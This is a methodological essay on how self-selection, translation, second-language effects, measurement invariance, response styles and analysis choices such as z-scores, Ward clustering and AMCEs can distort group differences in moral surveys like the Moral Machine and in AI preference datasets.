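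A correlation of 0.005 between supporting a position and taking part in a survey is small mainly because so few people take part, and it can still bias the result by several points. If the population is evenly split on a question, this correlation means that about 222 in every 100,000 supporters volunteer, compared with 178 in every 100,000 opponents. Supporters are then 25 percent more likely to take part, so the survey shows 55.6 percent support instead of 50. The usual margin of error, which assumes random selection, would be only 0.3 points. If ten times as many people took part and supporters were still 25 percent more likely to do so, the survey would still show 55.6 percent, with an even smaller margin of error.

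Election surveys show that correlations of this size are realistic, because their results can be checked against the vote count. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million volunteers, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a survey of 400 random respondents.

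Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis with a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans. The survey's organizers had chosen respondents from an online panel to match the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Despite this matching, the sample understated Trump's support before any weighting, with a ρ of −0.0030 among people who voted. In California, 4,035 respondents estimated Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as a random sample of 13 would. That figure includes respondents who did not vote, which makes the error slightly larger.

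Chooi then used the 2016 value of ρ to correct the 2024 results, which reduced the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. Researchers can't correct moral surveys this way, because there is no official count of whom a country wants a car to spare. Nor can they estimate ρ from the survey itself, since it includes only people who took part. So nobody can calculate the Moral Machine's effective sample size. It would also differ from question to question, because the decision to take part may be related to people's views on age but not to their views on pets.

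### Who visited the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues have demographic information for only about a fifth of the Moral Machine's visitors. They added an optional questionnaire four months after the site opened, and 492,921 people completed it. About 70 percent of participants were men, and most had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties. People who filled in the questionnaire made choices similar to those of visitors as a whole, so it probably did not attract people with unusual views. This comparison does not show whether visitors resembled people who never came to the site.

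Language also affected who took part. The site was only in English until November 2016. By March 2017 the researchers had added nine more languages, but not Hindi, Indonesian or Turkish, so many people in India, Indonesia and Turkey could use the site only if they knew another language or relied on the pictures. Visitors who read English in those countries were probably better educated than the average resident, a bias that doesn't arise in the United States or the UK.

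The comparisons between countries include only those with at least 100 respondents, and the national samples range from 101 to 448,125 people. This threshold limits random error only slightly. If 101 people each complete one session, they judge about 200 age dilemmas, and the AMCE for age has a margin of error of about ±0.12. The threshold doesn't reduce bias from self-selection, which can affect the largest sample as much as the smallest.

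To test whether the unusual mix of visitors mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted their American data. They divided respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared each cell's share of respondents with its share of the census data. They gave more weight to people from underrepresented cells, such as older women, and less to those from overrepresented ones. Twenty cells had no Moral Machine respondents, but these made up less than 4 percent of the census data. The reweighting barely changed the results, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, which was already one of the weakest.

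This offers limited reassurance, because reweighting can change a result only if the traits it uses are connected with people's answers, and visitors' age, gender, income and education made little difference to their choices in the dilemmas. The method also assumes, for example, that young male graduates who visited the site think like those who did not, an assumption that Awad and colleagues acknowledge. It can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as an interest in self-driving cars or a willingness to play a game about who should die. Awad and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries.

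They also argue that their visitors resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars early, whose views are worth knowing in their own right. That defense is reasonable for a manufacturer studying its customers but weaker for a regulator, because self-driving cars can also hit people who would never buy one.

The strongest preferences are nevertheless hard to explain by self-selection alone. In the Moral Machine, 74.5 percent of decisions spared the young. If half of a population always spared the young and half always spared the old, the first group would have to be almost three times as likely to visit the site to produce that result. Self-selection could more easily explain the weak preference for women, who were spared in about 56 percent of the gender dilemmas. In a population split evenly over gender, people who always spare women would have to be only 27 percent more likely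 to visit.

Bigman and Gray provide independent evidence about the averages. The American and British samples in their first study roughly matched the two populations, although the American one had 328 people older than 58 instead of the intended 467. When these participants had only two options, their answers closely followed the Moral Machine's worldwide pattern, so the pattern probably doesn't come from the young men who dominated the website. However, the participants belonged to an online panel and had also volunteered to answer questions on the internet, so they may share some biases with the website's users.

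### When selection differs between countries

Self-selection distorts the gap between two countries only if it biases their averages by different amounts. That can easily happen when internet users make up most of one country's population and a minority of another's. Suppose in both countries 70 percent of internet users and 50 percent of other people want a self-driving car to spare the young. If 90 percent of country A is online but only 40 percent of country B, the true averages are 68 percent and 58 percent. An online survey that reaches a perfect cross-section of internet users would find 70 percent in both countries and miss the 10-point gap.

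An online survey can also show a gap between countries where none exists. Suppose that everyone in country A is online and 60 percent favor the young. In country B, 40 percent of people are online, and 75 percent of them favor the young, compared with 50 percent of those offline. Overall, 60 percent of people in each country favor the young, but the survey would show a gap of 15 points.

Vaccination records can be used to measure this kind of error in real data. In 2021, researchers used Facebook to survey people in many countries about COVID-19. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers with official records in India and the United States. It covers periods chosen because the two countries had similar vaccination rates, May to September for India and February to May for the United States. The table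 shows the average share of adults who had received a first dose.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Official records | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Facebook survey, after weighting | 71.4% | 51.2% |
| Error | +36.8 points | +11.6 points |

According to the official records, the American rate was 5 points higher than the Indian rate, but in the survey the Indian rate was 20 points higher. The survey had about 25,000 responses a week in India and 250,000 in the United States, so random error can't explain the reversal.

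The Indian sample resembled its country's population much less than the American sample did. About 40 percent of Indian adults used Facebook actively, compared with 87 percent of American adults. Even after weighting, 74 percent of the Indian respondents had a college education, compared with 13 percent in the census. In the United States, the figures were 79 and 61 percent. Yet ρ was only about half as large in India as in the United States. The error was still larger in India because the survey reached a much smaller fraction of the population, so a low ρ does not by itself make a country's average trustworthy.

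Other comparisons from the same survey were much more accurate. In the United States, official records put women's vaccination rate about 7 points above men's, and the survey found a gap of about 5 points. The survey's overall rate was off by about 18 points in that analysis, but most of the error was the same for men and women, so it canceled out when they were compared. Week-to-week changes were also accurate to within about a point in both countries. If the same is true of moral surveys, self-selection is a stronger objection to the Moral Machine's differences between countries than to its finding that men and women mostly agree.

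Comparisons between places within one country can also be wrong. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, used the Facebook survey to rank American states by vaccination rate. The correlation between this ranking and the official one was only 0.31 in March 2021, but rose to 0.78 by May. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a random sample of addresses, estimated the national rate far more accurately.

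*Big data, big problems* (2021) replies to Bradley and colleagues that Meng's measure doesn't show whether a survey suits a particular purpose, such as tracking trends. The article argues that the Facebook survey was worth thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week for deciding where to send resources. Yang and colleagues' results support this defense for trends and for gaps between men and women, but not for comparing two countries' averages, which is how researchers have used the Moral Machine.

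None of this proves that self-selection created the Moral Machine's country differences. Vaccination depends heavily on access to health care, and internet users may differ from other people more in that access than in their views on sparing children. Bigman and Gray's samples can't show whether it did, because they cover only two wealthy Western countries.

Awad and colleagues also argue that the differences can be trusted because they follow economic and cultural patterns. For example, visitors from richer countries were less tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. But internet users probably differ more from the rest of the population in poorer countries, so the bias from self-selection may vary with wealth too. A link with national income could therefore reflect people's real views, who chose to take part, or both.

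### Who rates AI responses

Annotators also select themselves by signing up for paid work. According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, many come from large online panels and resemble neither the American nor the world population. Among the annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, 22 percent were Filipino and 22 percent Bangladeshi. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are younger and poorer than the average American.

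This mix matters if the traits that lead people to do the work also affect their judgments. Eckman and colleagues imagine a keen cyclist who agrees to label photographs of cars in bike lanes because such cars are annoying, and who then sees violations that other people don't. In studies they cite, annotators' age and education affected whether they saw a Wikipedia comment as an attack, and conservative annotators were less likely to flag anti-Black language. The Wikipedia study and one other also trained separate AI models on labels from different groups, such as women and men, and the models made different predictions.

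Changing the mix of annotators can reverse which reply a reward model scores higher. In the earlier example of the user struggling with a loss, suppose that 80 percent of religious annotators and 30 percent of non-religious ones prefer the spiritual reply. If 60 percent of the annotators are religious, the spiritual reply wins 60 percent of comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than the secular one. If only 20 percent are religious, it wins 40 percent and scores 0.41 lower. Nobody's values differ between the two cases, and every annotator may have answered carefully.

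Newer preference datasets draw on a wider range of people, but each has to choose between covering more countries and including more people from each. Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants through Prolific and made the British and American samples resemble the census. The dataset covers 75 countries, with an average of only 20 people per country. Even a random sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 points on an evenly divided question, so PRISM can show that people from many backgrounds disagree but provides little evidence about the average view in most of their countries. Community Alignment covers only five countries, and the toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected come from 1,095 people in two countries.

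Developers can try to correct an unrepresentative pool in three ways, according to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter. They can recruit more varied annotators, though many people have no interest in the work. They can give annotators training and detailed examples so that personal traits affect the labels less. This may suit a task with a correct answer, but on moral questions it would suppress the disagreement researchers want to measure. Or they can weight the answers, which requires knowing the annotators' relevant traits. Weighting is less reliable when online workers give false information about themselves, as some do to protect their privacy.

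### Answers written by AI

Some answers in an online survey or preference dataset may not come from a person. Participants can ask a chatbot what to answer, or get paid for a task that an AI agent completed. This can't explain the older results about self-driving cars, because the Moral Machine data end in December 2017 and Bigman and Gray collected theirs in 2019, years before ChatGPT became available. It could affect PRISM and everything collected since.

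The effect on a group's average depends on how many answers AI systems write and what those answers are. If b is the share written by AI, p the share of people who favor an option and q the share of AI answers that favor it, then:

observed share = (1 − b)p + bq

Suppose that 60 percent of people in group A and 50 percent in group B want a car to spare the young, and that AI systems choose this option 90 percent of the time. If AI writes a fifth of the answers in both groups, the survey shows 66 and 58 percent. Both figures are too high, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If AI writes none of the answers in group A but a quarter of those in group B, the survey shows 60 percent in both and the gap disappears. The share of AI answers could differ between groups if AI tools are more popular in one country, or if respondents there more often have to answer in a foreign language.

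AI answers in a preference dataset also make training circular, because the reward model learns partly from another AI system's choices instead of human ones. AI answers don't avoid the usual flaws of surveys either. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite evidence that language models, which learn from human data, show many of the same response biases as people.

Demographic tables can't show how many responses come from AI, because an AI system can claim any age or nationality. Traditional attention checks don't help much either. Bigman and Gray asked participants what day it had been yesterday and what they had eaten for breakfast, and a current chatbot can easily give a plausible answer to both. Survey researchers already use records of mouse movements and time spent on each screen to find careless respondents, and these might also expose a simple automated agent. They are less likely to catch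 a person who reads the question, asks a chatbot and clicks on its answer.

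## Translation and shared meaning

Even with representative samples, a survey can show a false gap between two countries if their residents are answering different questions. A translator may have made a mistake, which the usual check on a translation catches. The check misses two other problems: some people may be answering in a second language, which can affect moral judgments even when they understand every word, and a correctly translated word may still mean something different to the people who read it.

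### Translating the dilemmas

The Moral Machine researchers translated their website from English into nine languages by forward and back translation, with two bilingual native speakers for each language. In this procedure, one person translates the English text into German, for example, and another translates it back. Differences between the two English versions point to possible errors.

Back translation is good at catching mistakes such as a missing "not", but it can miss differences in tone. A translator could render the question "What should the self-driving car do?" in German with either "soll" or "sollte". Both translate back as "should", but "soll" sounds more like a question about the car's orders and "sollte" more like a request for advice.

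To test for an effect of language, Awad and colleagues repeated their comparison of countries without the answers of visitors who had opened a dilemma's written description. They found the same three clusters of countries, so the clusters are unlikely to come from faulty descriptions of the victims, such as an insulting translation of "large woman".

The check doesn't rule out every effect of language, because all visitors still read the question and the instructions. If few visitors opened the descriptions, the check removed few answers, so a similar result was likely. Pictures can cause misunderstandings too, since an icon of an executive or a homeless person may be easier to recognize in some countries than in others. The clusters could also stay the same even if the gaps between countries changed in size.

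The clusters are further evidence against translation errors. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues also divide the countries into nine smaller groups. Spain is in a group with Italy and Greece, while Mexico, Argentina and most of Spanish-speaking Latin America are in another. Portugal and Brazil are also in different groups, while Japan, China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which all have different main languages, are in the same one. An error in the Spanish translation would have affected both Spain and Mexico, so it can't easily explain why Latin America is in a different group from Spain, though a word with different connotations in Spain and Mexico could.

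Visitors who read the description of a dilemma showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. Awad and colleagues suggest that some characters were hard to recognize, in which case the published effects are too small. Visitors who opened the description may also have been more careful in general. Misread pictures work like swapping errors, so they would distort a gap between two countries most if they were more common in one. They could be more common where more people used phones, which showed smaller characters and only one outcome at a time. However, the differences between phones and desktop computers were not very large, and every preference had the same direction on both.

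### Answering in a second language

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) tested whether people judge the footbridge dilemma differently in a foreign language. They recruited 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel, and randomly assigned them to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later. In the native-language group, 20 percent said they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, compared with 33 percent in the foreign-language group.

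A second experiment, with 725 students, found a larger difference, with 18 percent willing to push the man in their native language and 44 percent in a foreign one. It included native Spanish speakers who had learned English and native English speakers who had learned Spanish, so it could separate the effect of using a foreign language from that of the culture associated with it. Spanish speakers were more willing to push him when they read the dilemma in English (47 percent) than in Spanish (19 percent), and English speakers were more willing in Spanish (40 percent) than in English (18 percent). If Spanish or English simply brought certain values to mind, both groups should have been more willing in the same language.

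Random answers can't explain the result either. By the formula for swapping errors, τ would have to be about 0.41 to raise 18 percent to 44 percent. The students also judged the switch dilemma, in which they could save five people by diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one. The same error rate would have lowered support for diverting the trolley from 81 to about 56 percent, but support was 80 percent in the foreign language. The estimates are less precise than they would normally be with this many students, because everyone in a classroom received the same language and their answers may not be independent, as the analysis assumes they are.

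Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to pushing someone. *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral* (Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that would also explain why the switch dilemma is different. On the footbridge, the rule against harming might have a strength of 10 and the wish to save more lives a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, they fall to 7.5 and 6, and the rule's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. In the switch dilemma, both might start at 8 and fall to 6, which leaves them balanced.

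Later research suggests that the effect is real but smaller than in Costa and colleagues' second experiment. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 estimates from 19 articles with 9,672 participants and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, as on the footbridge. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise the share who push the man from 20 percent to about 31 percent. For impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, the estimate was 0.11, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that there was no effect.

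*Not all bilinguals are the same*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, also found the foreign-language effect in footbridge dilemmas. People who knew the foreign language better were less likely to sacrifice someone. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, similarly reports that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones. However, *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the effect as very small even for personal dilemmas.

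The most recent test, *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), found no effect of language on people's choices. It reports two studies of native English speakers in the United States who were fluent in Spanish. The paper is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have results, so a null finding is less likely to go unpublished. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect an odds ratio of 1.64, which would, for example, raise the share choosing an option from 20 percent to about 29 percent. Participants gave an immediate answer to each dilemma, said how certain they felt, and then reconsidered it for as long as they liked. Their choices were about the same in both languages, but in the first study those who read Spanish took longer, felt less certain and changed their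 answers more often.

Answering in a second language could therefore distort a gap between countries without making anyone's values look different on average. If people are less certain in a second language and contradict themselves more, τ will be higher where more people answer in one. But Hu and colleagues' results don't establish this, because reconsidering an answer is different from contradicting it when asked the same question again.

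Most of these experiments tested people who had learned the foreign language at school. Bialek and colleagues instead interviewed 103 Tanzanians whose native language was Chagga and who had picked up Swahili, the national language, in daily life. In the stories, a man saves five people from a wildebeest stampede, but another villager dies as a result. Participants judged him about 1.15 points more moral on a 10-point scale when they heard the stories in Swahili than in Chagga. Bialek and colleagues warn that the language of a survey can distort comparisons between cultures, and they cite the Moral Machine as research where this matters.

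In their own study, a foreign-language effect is also hard to separate from a translation error. One interpreter translated the stories into both languages, and nobody independently checked the translations. If the Swahili version described the man more favorably, native speakers of Swahili would also have rated him higher. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem by testing native speakers of both languages.

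Reading in a second language probably has only a small effect on answers to the Moral Machine. Swerving a car is more like diverting a trolley than pushing a man, and many of the dilemmas only involve choosing which of two groups to save. Still, the site did not offer the main languages of countries such as Indonesia and Turkey, so many visitors there must have read the question in a second language, while most Americans read it in their first. The same difference can arise among annotators, for instance when Filipino and American annotators judge the same English replies. None of these experiments tested judgments of AI responses, which may depend more on tone and politeness than a decision about a trolley does.

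### When a word means different things

Someone who reads a correct translation in their native language may still understand the question differently from people elsewhere. In preference datasets, this is especially likely with broad terms such as "helpful", the example Ghafouri and colleagues use.

Suppose annotators in two countries compare two replies to a grieving user. One reply lists counseling services, and the other offers sympathy. All the annotators agree that the list is more informative and the sympathy more supportive. In country A, 80 percent of them take "helpful" to mean "informative", compared with 30 percent in country B, and the rest take it to mean "supportive". When asked which reply is more helpful, 80 percent choose the list in country A and 30 percent in country B, a gap of 50 percentage points, even though the annotators agree about what each reply offers.

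Neither asking the question again nor the other tests of a genuine preference can detect this problem. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" will still choose the list if researchers reword the rest of the question, and may use informative chatbots in daily life and prefer informative replies to other questions.

Researchers can look for such differences by interviewing annotators about how they understood the question. They can also compare annotators in two countries who answer most questions alike. A sharp difference on one question, known as differential item functioning, may mean that they understood it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the cause. If annotators hold different values, a developer might adapt the chatbot to each user, but if they understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question. The two causes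 can be hard to separate, since someone may take "helpful" to mean "supportive" because they think grieving people need support more than information.

A single score can also combine different attitudes under one label. The Moral Machine's age dilemmas set children against adults, adults against elderly people, and children against elderly people. Suppose people in country A spare a child over either an adult or an elderly person 90 percent of the time, but choose at random between an adult and an elderly person. People in country B spare either a child or an adult over an elderly person 90 percent of the time, but choose at random between a child and an adult. If the three pairings are equally common, both countries spare the younger side about 77 percent of the time. Their AMCEs for age are identical, although people in country A want to protect children and people in country B give less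 weight to elderly people.

### Testing for measurement invariance

When a questionnaire has several questions about the same attitude, researchers can test statistically for measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the attitude in the same way in every country. The usual model for each question is:

answer = a + b × attitude + random error

Here b is how much the answer rises as the attitude becomes stronger, and a is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each including the previous one.

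| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure of the attitudes |
| Metric | Also b for each question | How strongly the attitude is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also a for each question | Average attitudes |

Comparing average scores between countries requires scalar invariance, but moral questionnaires can fail more basic requirements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire groups its questions under five concerns, including harm, fairness and purity. In 2020 Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier published a test of its short version in 27 countries and found that the intended five-part structure fit the answers poorly. A country's average score for "fairness" means little if the fairness questions don't measure the same concern there.

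Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that a main cause is the arithmetic of scales with fixed endpoints, rather than differences in how people understand the questions. When two countries have very different averages, answers in one of them cluster near the end of the scale and have less room to vary together. Welzel and two colleagues offer a mathematical proof of this effect in *Against the Mainstream*, a later reply to critics.

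In an invented example, two yes-or-no questions measure the same view and people everywhere understand them in the same way, but each answer has a 10 percent chance of being the opposite of what the person thinks. In a country where half the people hold the view, the correlation between the two answers is 0.64. In a country where 95 percent hold it, the correlation is only about 0.25, because almost everyone agrees and the mistakes account for much of the remaining variation. A researcher who compared the correlations might wrongly conclude that the questions measure the same view in one country but not in the other.

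Welzel and colleagues prefer to judge a measure by whether it is related to other things as theory predicts. For example, researchers might expect a measure of support for personal freedom to be higher in countries with more democratic institutions.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reject several of these arguments. They point out that statistical models for ordered categories can account for answers that cluster at the end of a scale. They also object that validating a questionnaire by its correlations with other measures already assumes that its scores are comparable between countries. They use two examples to show that ignoring a lack of invariance can substantially distort a study's conclusions.

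The two sides also disagree about how the questions relate to what they measure. In one view, an attitude causes the answers, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer, so answers to related questions should vary together. In the other, the answers are components of a score, as a house, a car and savings are components of wealth, and they need not vary together. Welzel and colleagues take the second view of values, and Meuleman and colleagues reply that the justification for it is insufficient.

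*Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, another reply to Welzel and colleagues, agrees that relying narrowly on one kind of invariance test can mislead, especially when the data violate the test's assumptions. But it uses simulations and World Values Survey data to argue that a bias can also produce the correlations that theory predicts.

The cultural and economic patterns in the Moral Machine's country differences could also appear if people in different cultures understood the dilemmas differently. A failed invariance test is a reason to examine the individual questions and to check whether a gap remains when researchers ask in another way, but it doesn't show that the gap is false.

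Researchers could apply these tests to preference datasets in several languages, but published examples are hard to find. Ghafouri and colleagues write that current practice does not yet deal systematically with differences in interpretation. For the tests to work, annotators would need to answer several questions about each quality, such as whether a reply is useful, whether it solves the problem and whether they would recommend it. But most preference datasets record only which reply an annotator preferred.

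### Response styles and anchoring vignettes

People who understand a question in the same way may still use the scale differently. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they read, some choose the endpoints, and others stay near the middle. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. They can differ between countries, and language may contribute, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with statements more readily in a foreign language. One advantage of forced choice, such as the Moral Machine's choice between two pictures, is that people can't give extreme or middling answers. They can give such answers on the Moral Machine's sliders and in PRISM's ratings from 1 to 100.

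Invariance tests can miss a response style that affects every question equally. If people in one country add 10 points to every answer, their answers still vary together in the same way, and the statistical model can't distinguish this habit from a stronger attitude.

In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a solution called anchoring vignettes. Respondents answer the question of interest and also rate short descriptions of reference cases that are the same for everyone. Differences in how people rate these cases show how they use the scale. In one of King and colleagues' examples, people in China initially appeared to feel they had more say in government than people in Mexico did, but adjusting for how respondents rated the reference cases reversed this order.

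Researchers could apply the same method to AI feedback. For example, annotators in two countries could rate how harmful an AI response is, from 0 to 100, and then rate the same reference case.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI response | 60 | 80 |
| Reference case | 40 | 60 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 |

The 20-point gap in how harmful annotators rate the response may come entirely from a habit of giving higher ratings in country B. Annotators there also rate the reference case 20 points higher, and in both countries the response is rated 20 points above the reference case. Without the reference case, annotators in country B would seem to find the response more harmful.

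Subtraction works only if country B's ratings are higher by a constant amount. If annotators there also use a narrower part of the scale, a single reference case can mislead. Suppose two reference cases receive 20 and 60 in country A, but 50 and 70 in country B. An AI response receives 50 in country A and 65 in country B. The response is 30 points above the milder case in country A but only 15 points above it in country B, so subtracting the milder case's rating makes country B look more lenient. Yet in both countries the response lies three-quarters of the way from the milder case to the more serious one. King and colleagues also offered a method that uses only the order of the ratings, so it needs no assumption about the distances between them.

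Anchoring vignettes depend on two assumptions. Each person must use the scale the same way for the reference case and the AI response, and people in both countries must see the reference case as equally harmful. In the first example, suppose that only 10 of the 20 extra points for the reference case come from a habit of giving higher ratings, and that the other 10 arise because people in country B really find the case more harmful. The true gap for the AI response would then be 10 points, but subtracting all 20 would reduce it to zero. Reference cases therefore work best when there is little reason to expect real disagreement about them, and they need to be translated as carefully as the question they are meant to correct.

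## How the analysis produces group differences

Two researchers can analyze the same answers and report different gaps between groups. The gap depends partly on how they rescale the answers, which averages they compare, and whether they pool people or separate them.

### Standardized scores and clusters

To sort 130 countries into three clusters, Awad and colleagues began with nine AMCEs for each country, one for each feature of the dilemmas. They then standardized them. For each feature, they subtracted the average of all countries from each country's AMCE and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries are spread:

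z = (country's AMCE − average AMCE) / standard deviation

A z-score of 0 means a country's preference is average, and a negative z-score means it is weaker than average. The table shows three invented countries.

| Invented country | AMCE for age | Decisions that spare the young | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 72.5% | −1.2 |
| B | 0.49 | 74.5% | 0 |
| C | 0.53 | 76.5% | +1.2 |

People in countries A and C both spare the young about three-quarters of the time, with a gap of four percentage points between them. But a chart of z-scores puts the two countries on opposite sides of zero, as if one favored the old and the other the young. Z-scores also don't show how large a gap is. If the AMCEs were 0.29, 0.49 and 0.69, the z-scores would be the same, but the gap between A and C in how often people spare the young would be 20 points.

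Next, Awad and colleagues measured the distance between the countries in each of the 8,385 possible pairs. They squared the difference in each of the nine z-scores, added the squares and took the square root. They then grouped the countries using Ward's method, which starts with each country as its own cluster. Each step merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between the countries and the centers of their clusters. After 127 merges, three clusters remain.

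Standardization determines how much each feature counts in these distances. Plots in the supplement by Awad and colleagues show country AMCEs from roughly 0 to 0.1 for staying on course and from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for sparing humans over pets. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.08. A difference of 0.04 between two countries is then 2 standard deviations for staying on course but half a standard deviation for sparing humans over pets, so once squared it counts 16 times as much for staying on course. Two countries can therefore end up in different clusters partly because of a feature that has little effect on people's decisions. Leaving the features unstandardized is not neutral either, because those with the widest range would then dominate.

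Every country also counts equally, however few respondents it has. The age AMCE ranges from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across all countries, and its margin of error in the smallest samples is ±0.12, more than half of that range. Chance alone could move a country with few respondents from one cluster to another.

Ward's method produces clusters even when the data contain no natural groups. For example, if six countries had AMCEs of 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, the method could divide them into three pairs. The countries at 0.46 and 0.48 would then be in different clusters, although they are as similar as the two countries within each pair.

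Awad and colleagues compared Ward's method with three alternatives, using two indices of how compact and well separated the clusters are. Ward's method did well overall, but at three clusters, the number they reported, one alternative beat it on one index and another beat it on the other. They also compared their finer division into nine clusters with the nine cultural groups on a published map of world values. When they labeled each cluster with its most common cultural group, the label was right for 59 percent of countries, or 54 percent if no two clusters could share a label. Both figures were far higher than those for 1,000 random groupings. This is good evidence that the country differences are related to culture, but it doesn't show that the world has three kinds of moral opinion. If preferences changed gradually from one culture to the next, any sensible division would also match the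 map better than chance.

### Two yardsticks

For personal traits, Awad and colleagues used a different measure, unstandardized AMCEs, and found that no trait split visitors into groups with opposite preferences. This held even when they compared fairly extreme groups, such as people earning less than $10,000 a year with people earning more than $80,000, or the most religious quarter with the least religious. They concluded that individual differences were not essential information for policymakers.

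Countries also hardly split by the standard used for personal traits. Country AMCEs range from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for social status and are well above zero for age, species, lawfulness and the number of lives. Nearly every country favored women.

The sizes of the gaps are also closer than the two presentations suggest. The article reports that men were "0.06%" less likely than women to spare female characters. An effect that small would be lost in random error even with almost half a million respondents, so the figure is almost certainly a proportion, meaning six percentage points. That is smaller than the gap of about 15 points between the countries with the weakest and strongest preference for sparing women, but not negligible by comparison.

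However, two groups can lean the same way on every feature and still disagree about what a car should do. Suppose people in one country count a child's life as worth three elderly lives, while people in another count it as worth one and a half. Both would save one child over one elderly person. But if the choice were between one child and two elderly people, people in the first country would save the child and people in the second would save the two elderly people. A test for opposite preferences alone would miss this disagreement.

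### Direction and intensity

An unstandardized AMCE is also ambiguous, because it combines which way people lean with how much the feature matters to them. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can even point the opposite way from the majority's preference.

Imagine a survey that sets women against men and also varies how many people are on each side. (The Moral Machine's gender dilemmas always have equal numbers.) Of the respondents, 40 percent always spare the women. The other 60 percent save the larger group if there is one, and spare the men if the numbers are equal. The numbers are equal in a third of the dilemmas, and in the rest the larger group is female half the time. The women's survival rate is:

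0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.60

Women survive in 60 percent of dilemmas and men in 40 percent, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.20 in favor of women, even though most respondents favor men. This happens because the minority who favor women always choose by gender, while the majority do so in only a third of their choices.

The result also depends on the mix of dilemmas. If the numbers were always equal, the women would survive in only 40 percent of dilemmas and the AMCE would be −0.20. The AMCE averages over the other features of the dilemmas, so it depends on how common each feature is, as De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai emphasize. The Moral Machine's designers faced the same problem with traffic signals. They showed dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them, then reweighted the answers as if each case were equally common. They acknowledged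 that the original mix did not reflect real traffic, and the equal mix does not reflect it either.

Two countries can have different AMCEs even when the same share of people in each favors women, because the strength of people's preferences can differ. Suppose the respondents above live in country A. In country B, 40 percent also favor women and 60 percent favor men, but everyone decides by gender alone. The AMCE is 0.20 in country A and −0.20 in country B. The countries differ only in how people weigh gender against the number of lives, but a researcher might report that people in country A prefer women and people in country B prefer men.

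Abramson and colleagues also offer a way to calculate limits on how many people prefer a feature. A simple version works for the Moral Machine, where each age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one. Say that someone leans toward the young if they spare them more than half the time. The smallest possible share of such people occurs when they always spare the young and everyone else is almost evenly torn. If that share is x, then:

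share of decisions sparing the young = x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5x

Setting this equal to the observed 74.5 percent gives x = 0.49, which is the AMCE itself. The largest possible share is 100 percent, which would occur if everyone spared the young about three-quarters of the time. So the AMCE for age shows only that between 49 and 100 percent of visitors leaned toward the young. The AMCE for sparing women was 0.12, which gives a range of 12 to 100 percent.

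Other evidence can narrow this range. A large majority chose to save women in Bigman and Gray's two-option question, which suggests that most American and British visitors to the Moral Machine also leaned toward saving women.

Defenders of the AMCE reply that including intensity is an advantage. Even if nearly all voters preferred a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, handedness would decide almost no votes, because real candidates differ in ways that matter more. The AMCE would be close to zero, which correctly describes the effect of handedness on a candidate's vote share. The average effect of a drug also includes intensity, since a large benefit to a few patients can outweigh mild side effects in many.

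They also argue that ordinary conjoint data can't show how many people prefer a feature, because each person makes too few choices. In the Moral Machine, for example, a visitor sees two gender dilemmas per session. Someone who spares women 60 percent of the time would spare them in both dilemmas in 36 percent of sessions, in one dilemma in 48 percent, and in neither in 16 percent. Two choices are too few to tell which way such a person leans. To find out how many people prefer a feature, the defenders recommend asking them directly.

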